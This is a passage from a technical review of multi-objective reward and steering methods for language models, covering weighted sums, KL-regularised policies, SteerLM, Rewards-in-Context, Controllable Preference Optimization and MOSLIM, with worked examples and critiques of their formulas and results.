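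This is a problem when picking individual responses, whether as training examples, the case Gu and colleagues use to illustrate it, or as the best of several samples. But a policy can vary its answers. One that gives the plain list half the time and refuses the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the cautious list on both objectives. So a policy that always gives the cautious list isn't on the Pareto front of average scores.

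The argument generalises. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that the average scores achievable by policies that can randomise form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) concludes that weighted sums can then find the whole Pareto set. But with even weights, every mixture of plain lists and refusals has the same weighted sum, so the weights alone don't determine whether the policy refuses 10% or 90% of the time.

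A more serious difficulty is that a user reads one response rather than an average of many. Someone who wants a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness probably wants the cautious list, which the half-and-half policy never gives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the general point that linear functions do not always adequately express a user's preferences. So the objection is mostly wrong about what weighted sums can reach, but they can still be the wrong thing to maximise.

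The proof also assumes that every mixture of behaviours is available. A network has limited parameters, so it may be able to learn either of two behaviours but not the right mixture on every prompt. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies this in simple linear networks that share one layer between tasks. If the layer is too narrow, the tasks compete for capacity, and weighted sums trace the full front only under certain conditions. If it is wide enough, one solution is best for all tasks and any weights find it. Neither case describes a language model very well, since helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict however large the network is.

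Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best policy. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as input, finds such failures on some of its allocation problems. On inward-curving fronts, it reports better results from a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. It finds that the smooth version still performs poorly when the front has gaps.

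### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty breaks the ties between mixtures. For one prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sums run over all responses y, and π and π₀ are the probabilities under the policy and the starting model. To show that the solution given earlier is the best policy, write it as

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives

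R(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Put this into the objective, and it simplifies to

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. With a weighted sum as the reward,

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)) / β).

For any two responses a and b, this means

log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = log(π₀(a) / π₀(b)) + Σ wᵢ (rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)) / β.

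The log-odds are linear in the weights, so the probabilities change smoothly, at a rate that depends on β. The table gives the probability of the plain list if the starting model gives each of the three hunting answers a third of the time.

| Weight on helpfulness | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0% | 11% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 42% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 79% | 38% |

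With a very weak penalty, a small change in the weights can move the policy almost entirely from one response to another, but the weights hardly matter when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.1 and even weights, the policy also gives the cautious list 16% of the time, even though no weights would give that list the highest score.

Smooth change doesn't guarantee change in the expected direction. With two objectives weighted w and 1 − w, the formula implies that

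d(average r₁ − average r₂)/dw = Var(r₁ − r₂) / β,

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A variance can't be negative, so raising w never reduces the average of r₁ relative to that of r₂. But it can reduce r₁ itself. In the extreme case where r₂ is always twice r₁, the weighted sum is (2 − w)r₁, so moving all the weight onto r₁ halves the pressure to improve it. Real scores are never exact multiples of each other, but helpfulness and correctness can come fairly close, which is another reason to fix the scales before offering anyone the weights.

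### Rules that stop a high score from buying off a low one

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. A minimum rule prevents this by setting the reward to the lowest score:

R = min(r₁, …, rₙ).

The plain list and the refusal both get a reward of 0, and the cautious list wins with 0.4. The winner changes if the minimum is taken over a policy's overall results, a form of worst-case scalarisation that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses. The half-and-half policy then wins, because both of its averages are 0.5. To get a balance within every response, a developer has to take the minimum for each response before averaging.

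The minimum rule rewards improvement only in the weakest score, and it works only if the scores' levels are comparable. For example, adding 5 to every harmlessness score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses, but it could stop harmlessness from ever being the minimum.

A threshold rule, which is less strict, maximises one objective among responses that reach a set level on another. For example, it might choose the most helpful response with a harmlessness score of at least 0.3. In tasks with many steps, this can go wrong if the agent checks the threshold against averages. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example in which such an agent settles on a policy that another available policy dominates. The risk is lower for a single reply that gets one set of scores at the end, since the developer can check the threshold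 directly.

Liu, Dong and colleagues used a threshold to keep their policies from losing accuracy as they learned to be brief, a problem that changing the weights had not solved. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the policies had learned brevity first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then set the threshold by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original model's 85.6%. This rule also made the weights usable again, since lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

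The log-sigmoid transformation is a softer way to keep a high score from making up for a low one. A sum of logs is the log of a product, so adding the transformed scores gives the log-probability that a response is good enough on every objective, assuming the judgements are independent. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both objectives with one that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores have the same sum, but the probability of being good on both objectives is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, so the transformed reward favours the first.

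They tested this on a small PaLM 2 model from Google, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. At the same distance from the starting model, responses beat its median on both objectives more often with the transformed sum than with the best weighted sum. The advantage also appeared when they picked the best of up to 191 samples without training, so it doesn't come only from better optimisation. The test favours their method, since it measures success on both objectives at once, which the transformation aims for.

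Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set priorities through reference scores instead of weights. If the reference score for helpfulness is lower, responses pass it sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. A user's instruction would then have to specify what level is good enough on each objective, which is closer to a target level than to a preference vector.

### Predicting the weights from the request

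With all these rules, someone still has to choose the weights or thresholds, and few users know whether they want 0.6 or 0.7 on honesty. ArmoRM's gate, which is part of the reward model, predicts the weights from the request. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate small network, called an adapter, to do this.

The adapter, built on a compact text encoder called XLM-RoBERTa, reads the prompt and outputs one weight per objective. Its training targets come from ordinary comparison data. For each prompt, Liu, Xu and colleagues take the response that people preferred, score it with every reward model, and convert the scores into weights with a softmax:

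wₖ = e^(rₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/τ), with τ = 0.1.

The adapter learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone. This assumes that a preferred response already shows the right balance. If people chose an accurate but dull answer to a technical question, for example, accuracy must matter more for that question.

That inference is unreliable. With τ at 0.1, scores of 0.5 and 0.3 become weights of 88% and 12%, so small differences matter a lot. Adding 0.2 to every score from one reward model doesn't affect its Bradley-Terry training, but it multiplies that objective's weight relative to the others by 7.4. A high score also doesn't show that a quality was important. Almost any answer about soup is harmless, so the soup question may get a large weight on harmlessness, even though that weight is least useful there. The targets also ignore the rejected response, which could have shown what decided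 the choice.

Liu, Xu and colleagues use the adapter in two ways. In PRO-MORLHF, the weights go only into the reward. The policy trains on a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that change for each prompt, and the user doesn't specify anything. In PRO-WIC, the weights also go into the policy's prompt as text, where a user can replace them. This version still needs preference-specific training, in the form of supervised fine-tuning on prompts labelled with weights.

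Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained with PRO-MORLHF using four reward models for the UltraFeedback objectives. GPT-4o judged the results. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give win rates against older GPT-4 models, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates here are adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
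| PPO, one overall reward | 39.8% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| MORLHF, equal weights | 44.8% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| PRO-MORLHF, predicted weights | 50.4% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

Matching the weights to the request beat equal weights by 19 points on Arena-Hard, but the equal-weight policy did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that something went wrong with it. The lead over PPO with a single reward is probably a fairer measure, at 8 points on Arena-Hard and 0.12 on MT-Bench. Liu, Xu and colleagues also didn't test weights shuffled between prompts, so it isn't clear whether the gains came from matching the weights to the request.

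In tests on LLaMA-7B, PRO-WIC mostly outscored Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which samples random preferences during its later training. With equal weights in the prompt, PRO-WIC scored 0.57 on harmlessness and 2.10 on helpfulness, against 0.34 and 2.00 for RiC. With humour as a third objective, PRO-WIC led clearly on harmlessness (0.47 against 0.03) and humour (1.03 against 0.65) but fell just behind on helpfulness (1.28 against 1.31). These gains are more convincing because the two methods are so similar. They suggest that training on plausible weights works better than training on random ones, even when the user later supplies different weights.

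The paper's theorem does not prove its claim that adaptive weights beat fixed ones, because it only gives lower bounds on how far each policy falls short of the best one. The bound for fixed weights stays above zero, while the bound for the adapter shrinks to zero as training data grows. A lower bound of zero does not limit how large the adapter's shortfall can be, so proving the claim would require an upper bound for the adapter.

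## How did earlier methods make a model read preferences in its prompt?

An ordinary fine-tuned model barely responds to a tag like "80% harmless", because its training never linked such numbers to responses. The methods of 2023 and 2024 mostly taught this link through supervised fine-tuning. Researchers added a description of each response's qualities to its prompt and trained the policy to produce that response. Users could then describe the qualities they wanted. In all these methods, the prompt steers the policy, not the reward model.

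### Labelling answers with their own scores

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations with human ratings. They picked seven of the ratings, rescaled them to run from 0 to 9, and wrote them as a line of text just before the response.

In their example the line begins "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9" and continues in the same form, without spaces, through creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness.

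Training has four steps.

1. A language model learns to write this line after reading a prompt and a response. It is a multi-objective reward model that gives its scores as text.
2. This model labels more data, including 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which has no such ratings.
3. A new policy learns to write each response from its prompt and its line of ratings. The loss is −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, v, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, v is the line of ratings and yₜ is the t-th token of the response.
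4. The policy answers the training prompts with quality set to 9. The first model rates the new answers, and the policy trains on them again, with the ratings they earned in place of the ones in the request.

Training on bad responses is useful because a poor answer labelled "quality:1" shows the policy what quality 1 looks like. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model on all of Open Assistant, including the bad answers, and had GPT-4 score its answers to 80 questions. The model's total score was 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's without ratings in the prompts, 96.2% with the human ratings, and 104.2% with the full recipe.

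These results come from always requesting top quality, which is valuable but isn't really steering. The tests of steering were smaller and less impressive. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the average score from an automatic toxicity detector at every step, but only from 0.063 to 0.104 on a scale of 0 to 1. Humour worked more like a switch. When asked for a joke, the model told one at level 9 but replied "I don't know any jokes" at level 6 or below.

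Later papers kept this format. *HelpSteer* (2023) used the same method but changed the ratings to a scale of 0 to 4, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tunes a model on prompts that begin "Attributes: label:level" as a baseline for its own method.

### Turning weights into requested scores

SteerLM requires the user to choose a target level for each quality. People often know only which quality matters more to them, which is a weight, and the two kinds of request can lead to very different answers. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasp nest, and three possible answers have these invented scores out of 5:

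| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions, with protective clothing | 5 | 4 |
| Vague tips | 3 | 4 |
| Refusal | 1 | 5 |

The target "helpfulness 3" matches the vague tips exactly. With the weights "30% helpful, 70% harmless", the full instructions score highest at 4.3, against 3.7 for the vague tips and 3.8 for the refusal. With "10% helpful, 90% harmless", the refusal scores highest. No weights would select the vague tips, because the full instructions are just as harmless and more helpful. A user can therefore request a mediocre answer on purpose with a target level but not with weights, which always favor the best answer under some set of priorities.

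*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets the user give weights, which a program converts into target scores for the policy. The policy's prompt consists of the request followed by a marker and a number for each reward. With two rewards, it might end `<R1> 0.8 <R2> −0.3`. The numbers are reward-model scores, standardised across the dataset and rounded to one decimal place.

The policy first trains on existing responses labelled with their scores, as in SteerLM. Few of these responses score highly on several rewards at once, so Yang and colleagues added an online stage. The policy generates 20,000 new responses to prompts that request a random value for one reward and the maximum for all the others, and the reward models score them. Yang and colleagues drop any response that scores below the 70th percentile on every reward, then train the policy on the rest, mixed with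 original data that passed the same filter.

Weights only come in once training is over. The obvious conversion is linear:

requested scoreᵢ = minᵢ + wᵢ (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest scores on reward i in the training data. This works badly for a user who cares about both qualities equally, since it requests a middling score on each, even if some response does better on both. Yang and colleagues derived alternatives by maximising the weighted sum within a simplified boundary of achievable scores. The version they used requests the maximum for any reward with a weight of at least 1/N, where N is the number of rewards, and otherwise

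requested scoreᵢ = minᵢ + N wᵢ (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

For two rewards that both run from −2 to 2, the conversions give:

| Weights | Linear conversion | RiC's conversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.2 and −1.2 | 2 and −0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

In experiments with LLaMA-2-7B, RiC's conversion produced a better front than the linear one. RiC also beat both MORLHF and Rewarded Soups on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large advantage on summaries. Yang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the base model already wrote faithful summaries, and that the other two methods damaged this ability through ordinary supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. RiC started from the base model and could restore faithfulness by requesting it in the prompt.

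### Training the policy to obey the tag

Supervised training shows the policy what a level-3 answer looks like, but never penalises it for giving a level-5 answer to a level-3 request. Wang, Dong and colleagues make this criticism of SteerLM, and their SteerLM 2.0 trains the policy towards an explicit target. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy for requested ratings a satisfies

P(y | x, a) ∝ P(y | x) × P(a | x, y).

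SteerLM 2.0 aims to make a response likely if it is a natural answer to the prompt and the reward model would probably give it the requested ratings. It samples several responses from the original SteerLM policy and uses them to reduce the KL divergence between the new policy and this ideal distribution.

Guo and colleagues used comparisons instead. Their Controllable Preference Optimization puts a tag in angle brackets, such as "Helpfulness:5", before the request. A prompt can have tags for one, two or three objectives. The supervised stage trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 114,000 examples; 60,000 are ordinary conversations, and the rest have tags.

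The next stage adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the formula from the previous section, in which the reward equals β log(π*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley-Terry loss can be written with the policy's own probabilities. Guo and colleagues add the tag c to each of them:

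loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x, c) / π₀(y⁺ | x, c)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x, c) / π₀(y⁻ | x, c)] ).

Here π₀ is the policy after the supervised stage, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The tag also decides which response is which. Each response gets a total

R = Σᵢ ωᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ = −λᵢ|pᵢ − cᵢ| if the tag sets a level cᵢ for objective i, and gᵢ = pᵢ if it doesn't. The pᵢ are the response's ratings, and ωᵢ and λᵢ are fixed constants. The response with the higher total becomes y⁺.

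Suppose response A is rated 5 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, and response B is rated 3 and 4. With ω at 1 and λ at 0.5, the tag "Helpfulness:5" gives totals of 4 for A and 3 for B. The tag "Helpfulness:3" reverses them, so the policy learns to avoid the more helpful answer. But a difference in honesty can outweigh the tag. If A's honesty were 5 and B's were 3, A would be preferred under "Helpfulness:3" too, by 4 to 3, because honesty has no tag and a higher rating for it always raises the total.

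The effect on obedience was large. The table gives average scores on MT-Bench, out of 10, for each requested level of helpfulness.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised stage only | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Supervised stage, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO with tags | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

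Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control that the supervised stage had taught, while DPO with tags more than doubled its range. The levels were very unevenly spaced. Going from level 2 to 3 added 3.2 points, but going from 4 to 5 added almost nothing. For honesty, level 3 scored lower than level 2.

Guo and colleagues also say their method eases the conflict between objectives, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their policy averages 7.69 across tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against 6.38 for ordinary DPO on the same data. That average comes from giving each test the tag that matches what it measures. With the same tag on every test, the best average is 6.71, and "Harmlessness:5" cuts the helpfulness score to 4.09. The higher average therefore applies only when someone knows which quality each request needs and sets the tag to match, not to a general-purpose assistant with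 a fixed tag.

### Requests that no answer can satisfy

A user who sets several levels at once may ask for a combination that no response can achieve. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of summarising *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. A very helpful summary that short may be impossible, and a policy trained only on real responses has had no examples with those scores, so its behaviour is hard to predict.

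RiC's prompts often specify combinations of rewards outside its training labels. With even weights, for example, the prompt specifies the maximum for every reward, which few if any responses achieve. Yang and colleagues rely on the policy to generalise beyond those labels, and their results suggest that it does so reasonably well for the rewards they tested. Their online stage probably helps, since it adds training examples closer to what users will request.

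Wang, Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing levels with a direction. In their method, Directional Preference Alignment, the system prompt (text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour) begins with a unit vector, a list of numbers whose squares sum to one. For example, ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ requests more helpfulness and less verbosity. The reward is

R = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂,

so some available response always scores highest, whatever the direction. This is close to a preference vector, but a direction can have negative numbers and so can penalise a quality. If a long answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a short one scores 65 and 40, then ⟨1, 0⟩ favours the long answer by 80 to 65, while ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ favours the short one by 28 to 22.

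The policy learns directions through rejection sampling. For each prompt, Wang, Lin and colleagues drew five directions between ⟨1, 0⟩ and ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩. The policy generated 16 responses for each direction, and they kept the one with the highest reward. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the supervised model on these responses, with the direction in the system prompt, and repeated the process four times. The first round required a policy that could already vary its answers on request, so they trained a SteerLM model to generate the responses.

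After one round, the policy traded off helpfulness against verbosity better than SteerLM or a well-known DPO-trained model from the same starting point, and each further round improved the trade-off. But the reward model used to measure this had also picked the training examples. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, the policy still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that closely fits their reward model may not score well with a different judge.

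### Replacing numbers with symbols or sentences

A direction is still written as digits, which language models often handle badly. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the well-known mistake of thinking that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and argues that putting raw rewards in a prompt invites similar errors. Its method does the arithmetic outside the policy and gives the policy a single symbol.

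The method starts by training about ten utility functions, small neural networks that turn the scores on all objectives into one number. Each function's output rises when any score rises, but the functions have different shapes, so one might favour balanced scores and another a very high score on humour. Every function rates each training response, and each rating is converted to a percentile among all the responses. The prompt then gets a marker named max_utility_index and a letter for the function on which the response ranks highest. In one example, a response reaches its best rank, about the 68th percentile, on the third function, so its prompt ends with the letter c. The policy is then trained on these prompts with ordinary supervised training, followed by online rounds like RiC's.

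When someone supplies weights, a program converts them linearly into target scores, feeds the scores to the ten functions, and passes on the letter of the function with the highest output. On LLaMA-2-7B, Cheng and colleagues report better Pareto fronts than RiC and Rewarded Soups. Their method used 11.3 GPU hours, compared with 20.3 for RiC and 69.5 for Rewarded Soups.

It isn't clear that avoiding digits caused the improvement. UC-MOA also changes how responses get their labels, and Cheng and colleagues found that linear functions, which also use letters, did worse than curved ones, so the shape of the functions matters too. Ten letters limit users to ten settings, however finely they state their weights. The program also compares raw outputs when it picks a letter, although training used percentiles, so a function that tends to produce large numbers could be chosen for many different users.

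The other way to avoid numbers is to describe the preference in ordinary language. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) did this with Janus, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The prompt is a system message, a line break and the user's request, all between the markers that open and close a user's turn. One system message gives the model the role of "an adept Python mentor" whose audience understands basic programming, and calls for several ways to tackle each problem.

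The training data is almost entirely synthetic. For each of about 66,000 requests, GPT-4 Turbo generated three sets of preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. It turned each set into a system message and wrote a matching response, which gave 197,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Lee, Park and colleagues also tried adding DPO, which raised the average score slightly.

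Human judges compared answers to 921 prompts with new system messages. They rated Janus at least as good as Mistral's instruction-tuned model 75.2% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4 66.4% of the time. It is uncertain how much of this comes from following the system message. When Lee, Park and colleagues removed the messages at test time, Janus's score dropped only slightly, even though the marking criteria were written to fit those messages. Training on the same responses without system messages gave 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for the full method and 3.88 for training on generally helpful responses. So nearly half of the improvement came from training on richer responses, even without a stated preference to follow.

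### What the formats let a user ask for

The last row of the table is the tag that Lee, Cho and Park taught through reinforcement learning, included for comparison.

| Method | What the policy reads | What it requests | Preference-specific fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SteerLM | quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:6 and so on | A target level for every attribute | Rated responses, then the policy's own responses with new ratings |
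| RiC | A marker and a number for each reward | Reward-model scores, computed from weights | Scored responses, then new ones near the front |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | Helpfulness:5 | A target level for some objectives and as much as possible of the rest | Tagged responses, then tagged comparisons |
| Directional Preference Alignment | 0.8 and −0.6 | The best response in a direction | The best of 16 responses for each direction |
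| UC-MOA | A letter | The best response under one of about ten functions | Responses labelled with a letter |
| Janus | A paragraph of instructions | A response that fits a description | 197,000 synthetic responses |
| Weight tag | Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. | The best response under those weights | None |

Target levels suit someone who wants less than the maximum, such as a game designer writing dialogue for a rude character. Weights and directions suit someone who wants the best available compromise between objectives. A description can cover things that no head scores, like what the reader already knows, but it is harder to check whether the policy's output matches it. A description also leaves vague how much of one objective to trade for another. "Be careful, but still useful" could mean a weight of 0.6 on harmlessness or 0.9.

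### Should supervised training carry the preferences?

Supervised training is appealing because it is simple and stable. SteerLM uses only the ordinary text-prediction loss on a fixed dataset, while PPO has to generate responses throughout training, needs much more memory and is difficult to tune. Dong and colleagues add that raters can score each response once, on its own, instead of comparing it with several others and repeating the work as the policy improves. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose rejection sampling over PPO for similar reasons.

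The main objection is that the preferences have to be in the data from the start. To make an existing chat model steerable, a developer needs labelled responses and another round of fine-tuning, and adding an objective means scoring every response again. The collapse under ordinary DPO shows that the order of training also matters, because a developer who teaches the tags first and then optimises in the usual way could lose most of the control.

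Fine-tuning on labelled responses can also degrade the model's text. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) built its own version of SteerLM for dialogue and found that it drifted from the original supervised model and reached a very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned its text low probability. DPO didn't have this problem. The version differed from Dong and colleagues' recipe in several ways, including where the training responses came from, so the result is better evidence of a risk in the general approach than of a flaw in SteerLM.

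The methods have also become less simple. SteerLM, RiC, Directional Preference Alignment and UC-MOA all have stages in which the policy writes new responses, a model scores them and training continues on the results, which is most of what reinforcement learning does. The extra stage added only half a percentage point in SteerLM, but it clearly improved the Pareto fronts of the other three.

RiC still uses less compute than MORLHF, though the advantage is smaller than the published comparisons suggest. RiC took 153 GPU hours and MORLHF took 1,477, but MORLHF trained five separate policies, at about 295 hours each. Lee, Cho and Park showed that reinforcement learning can cover all the preference weights in about one ordinary run. Compared with a method like that, RiC would save about half the compute instead of nine-tenths. MOSLIM also uses reinforcement learning to train one policy for all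 the weights. It keeps tags in the prompt but drops the supervised stage that taught earlier policies to read them.

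## How does MOSLIM steer without preference-specific fine-tuning, and how well does it work?

MOSLIM uses the same kind of tag as Controllable Preference Optimization: the name of an objective and a target level, such as "helpfulness 4", in angle brackets before the user's request. For Controllable Preference Optimization, Guo and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate tens of thousands of tagged answers. Zhang and two colleagues at Alibaba skip that stage in MOSLIM, so their policy has never seen a tag when reinforcement learning begins and learns what tags mean only from the rewards.

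Zhang and colleagues leave preference tags out of supervised fine-tuning because developers use that stage mostly to build skills such as maths and coding, and leave human preferences to reinforcement learning. Tagging would also require someone to decide how helpful, honest and harmless each training example is, and it is hard to say what would make a solution to an equation harmless. Skipping fine-tuning with tags also lets developers start from published models. The argument is sensible, but reinforcement learning on maths would raise the same difficulty, because the reward model would have to judge the same answers. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training on general conversation.

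### A classifier with three heads

MOSLIM's reward model reads a request and a response, and has one head each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each head divides a total probability of 1 among the levels of its objective:

pᵢ(level j) = e^(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(zᵢₖ),

where zᵢⱼ is the raw output of head i for level j.

The labels are GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and honesty in UltraFeedback and of harmlessness in UltraSafety. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ratings in four ways to see how many levels a classifier can handle. Helpfulness and honesty each have five, three, two or one level, depending on the version, while harmlessness always has two. For each version, they trained classifiers with 7, 57 and 72 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen2 family.

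MOSLIM predicts a distribution, an idea taken from an earlier reward model that estimates how a group of annotators would split. In MOSLIM, each label is one level from a single GPT-4 rating, so a probability of 0.5 on level 4 reflects the classifier's uncertainty, not disagreement between people.

The paper's training loss has a problem too. It starts with the ordinary classification loss for each head, but the formula that combines the heads isn't the sum of those losses:

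loss = −Σⱼ Lⱼ log( Σᵢ e^(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ Σᵢ e^(zᵢₖ) ),

where Lⱼ marks the levels in the label. This adds the heads' outputs for each level before taking the log, so it loses track of which head produced them.

Suppose a classifier has two heads with two levels each, and the correct answers are level 1 for the first head and level 2 for the second. With raw outputs of (2, 0) and (0, 2), both heads give the correct level a probability of 0.88, and their separate losses add up to 0.25. If the heads swap outputs, both strongly favor the wrong level, and the losses add up to 4.25. The combined formula gives 1.39 in both cases, so a classifier trained on it could not learn which head should give which answer.

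MOSLIM's classifiers did learn something, so the formula is probably a misprint. The notation next to it concatenates the heads' outputs, which suggests a single softmax over all the levels of all the objectives. That would be yet another method, because the three objectives would share a total probability of 1.

### From a tag to a reward

One step of training goes as follows.

1. A program picks between one and three objectives at random, picks a random level for each, and puts the resulting tag before a prompt.
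2. The policy reads the tag and the prompt and writes a response.
3. The program removes the tag. The reward model reads the prompt and the response, and gives a probability for every level of every objective.
4. The program looks up the probability of each level that the tag requested and combines these probabilities into one reward.

The tag therefore steers only the policy. The reward model evaluates a response the same way whatever the user asked for, and the program selects which of its outputs count. Suppose the helpfulness head gives a response probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10 for levels 1 to 5. The response then scores well under the tag "helpfulness 4" and badly under "helpfulness 5".

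Raw probabilities from different heads aren't comparable, because a head with two levels usually gives each of them more probability than a head with five. Zhang and colleagues therefore standardise them:

R = (1/k) Σᵢ mᵢ (pᵢ − μᵢ) / sᵢ.

Here k is the number of objectives, and pᵢ is the probability of the requested level on objective i. The mean μᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ are for that level's probability, and the program keeps a separate pair for every level of every head. The mask mᵢ is 1 if the tag names objective i and 0 if it doesn't.

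For example, suppose a tag asks for helpfulness 4 and harmlessness 2, the higher of its two levels, and doesn't mention honesty. With invented numbers:

| Objective | Requested level | Probability | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Honesty | None | Not used | Not used | Not used | 0 (masked) |

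The reward is (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1.

If the tag asks only for helpfulness 4, the same response meets that request just as well as before, but its reward falls to (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 because the formula still divides by three, the total number of objectives. Dividing by the number of objectives in the tag would give a reward of 1.5 for the earlier tag with two objectives and 2 for this one.

Because the reward is smaller but the KL penalty is not, a prompt with one request moves the policy less than a prompt with three. The fixed divisor has some merit, though, because it gives "helpfulness 4" the same weight whether or not the user asks for anything else. Dividing by the number of named objectives would weaken each request whenever the user added another.

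### What the mapping rewards

The classifier's loss ignores the order of the levels, and so does the reward. Take two responses to a prompt tagged "helpfulness 4". The classifier divides the first evenly between levels 4 and 5, and the second evenly between levels 4 and 1. Both have a probability of 0.50 on level 4, so both get a standardised score of 2, even though the second response may be useless. Guo and colleagues' reward, which subtracts the distance between the actual and requested ratings, avoids this. The same classifier could do so as well, with a reward such as

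−Σⱼ pⱼ × |j − requested level|,

which gives −0.5 for the first response and −1.5 for the second.

Ignoring the order of the levels also makes learning harder. Suppose a policy is asked for level 4 and its answers improve from level 1 to level 3. A perfect classifier assigns both kinds of answer zero probability of being level 4, so the reward doesn't increase. An uncertain classifier probably gives the level 3 answers a somewhat higher reward, because it is more likely to mistake them for level 4, so it may train the policy better.

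Zhang and colleagues also say that standardising turns each probability into a sample from a Gaussian, or bell curve, so that scores on different objectives can be added. Standardising gives the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but it doesn't change the shape of their distribution. Suppose a confident head gives 90% of responses a probability of about 1 of being harmless, and the other 10% a probability of about 0. The mean is about 0.9 and the standard deviation about 0.3. When the tag asks for harmlessness, harmless responses all score about 0.33 and harmful ones about −3, so the scores don't form a bell curve.

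That imbalance might be welcome where it heavily punishes rare harmful answers, but with other objectives it can produce strange priorities. Suppose honesty level 1 is rare, with a mean probability of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while helpfulness level 5 is common, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A response that certainly has the requested level scores 19.6 for honesty 1 but only 2 for helpfulness 5. If a tag asks for both, dishonesty can raise the policy's reward far more than helpfulness can. This weighting is a side effect of how often each level occurs and how sure the classifier tends to be about it.

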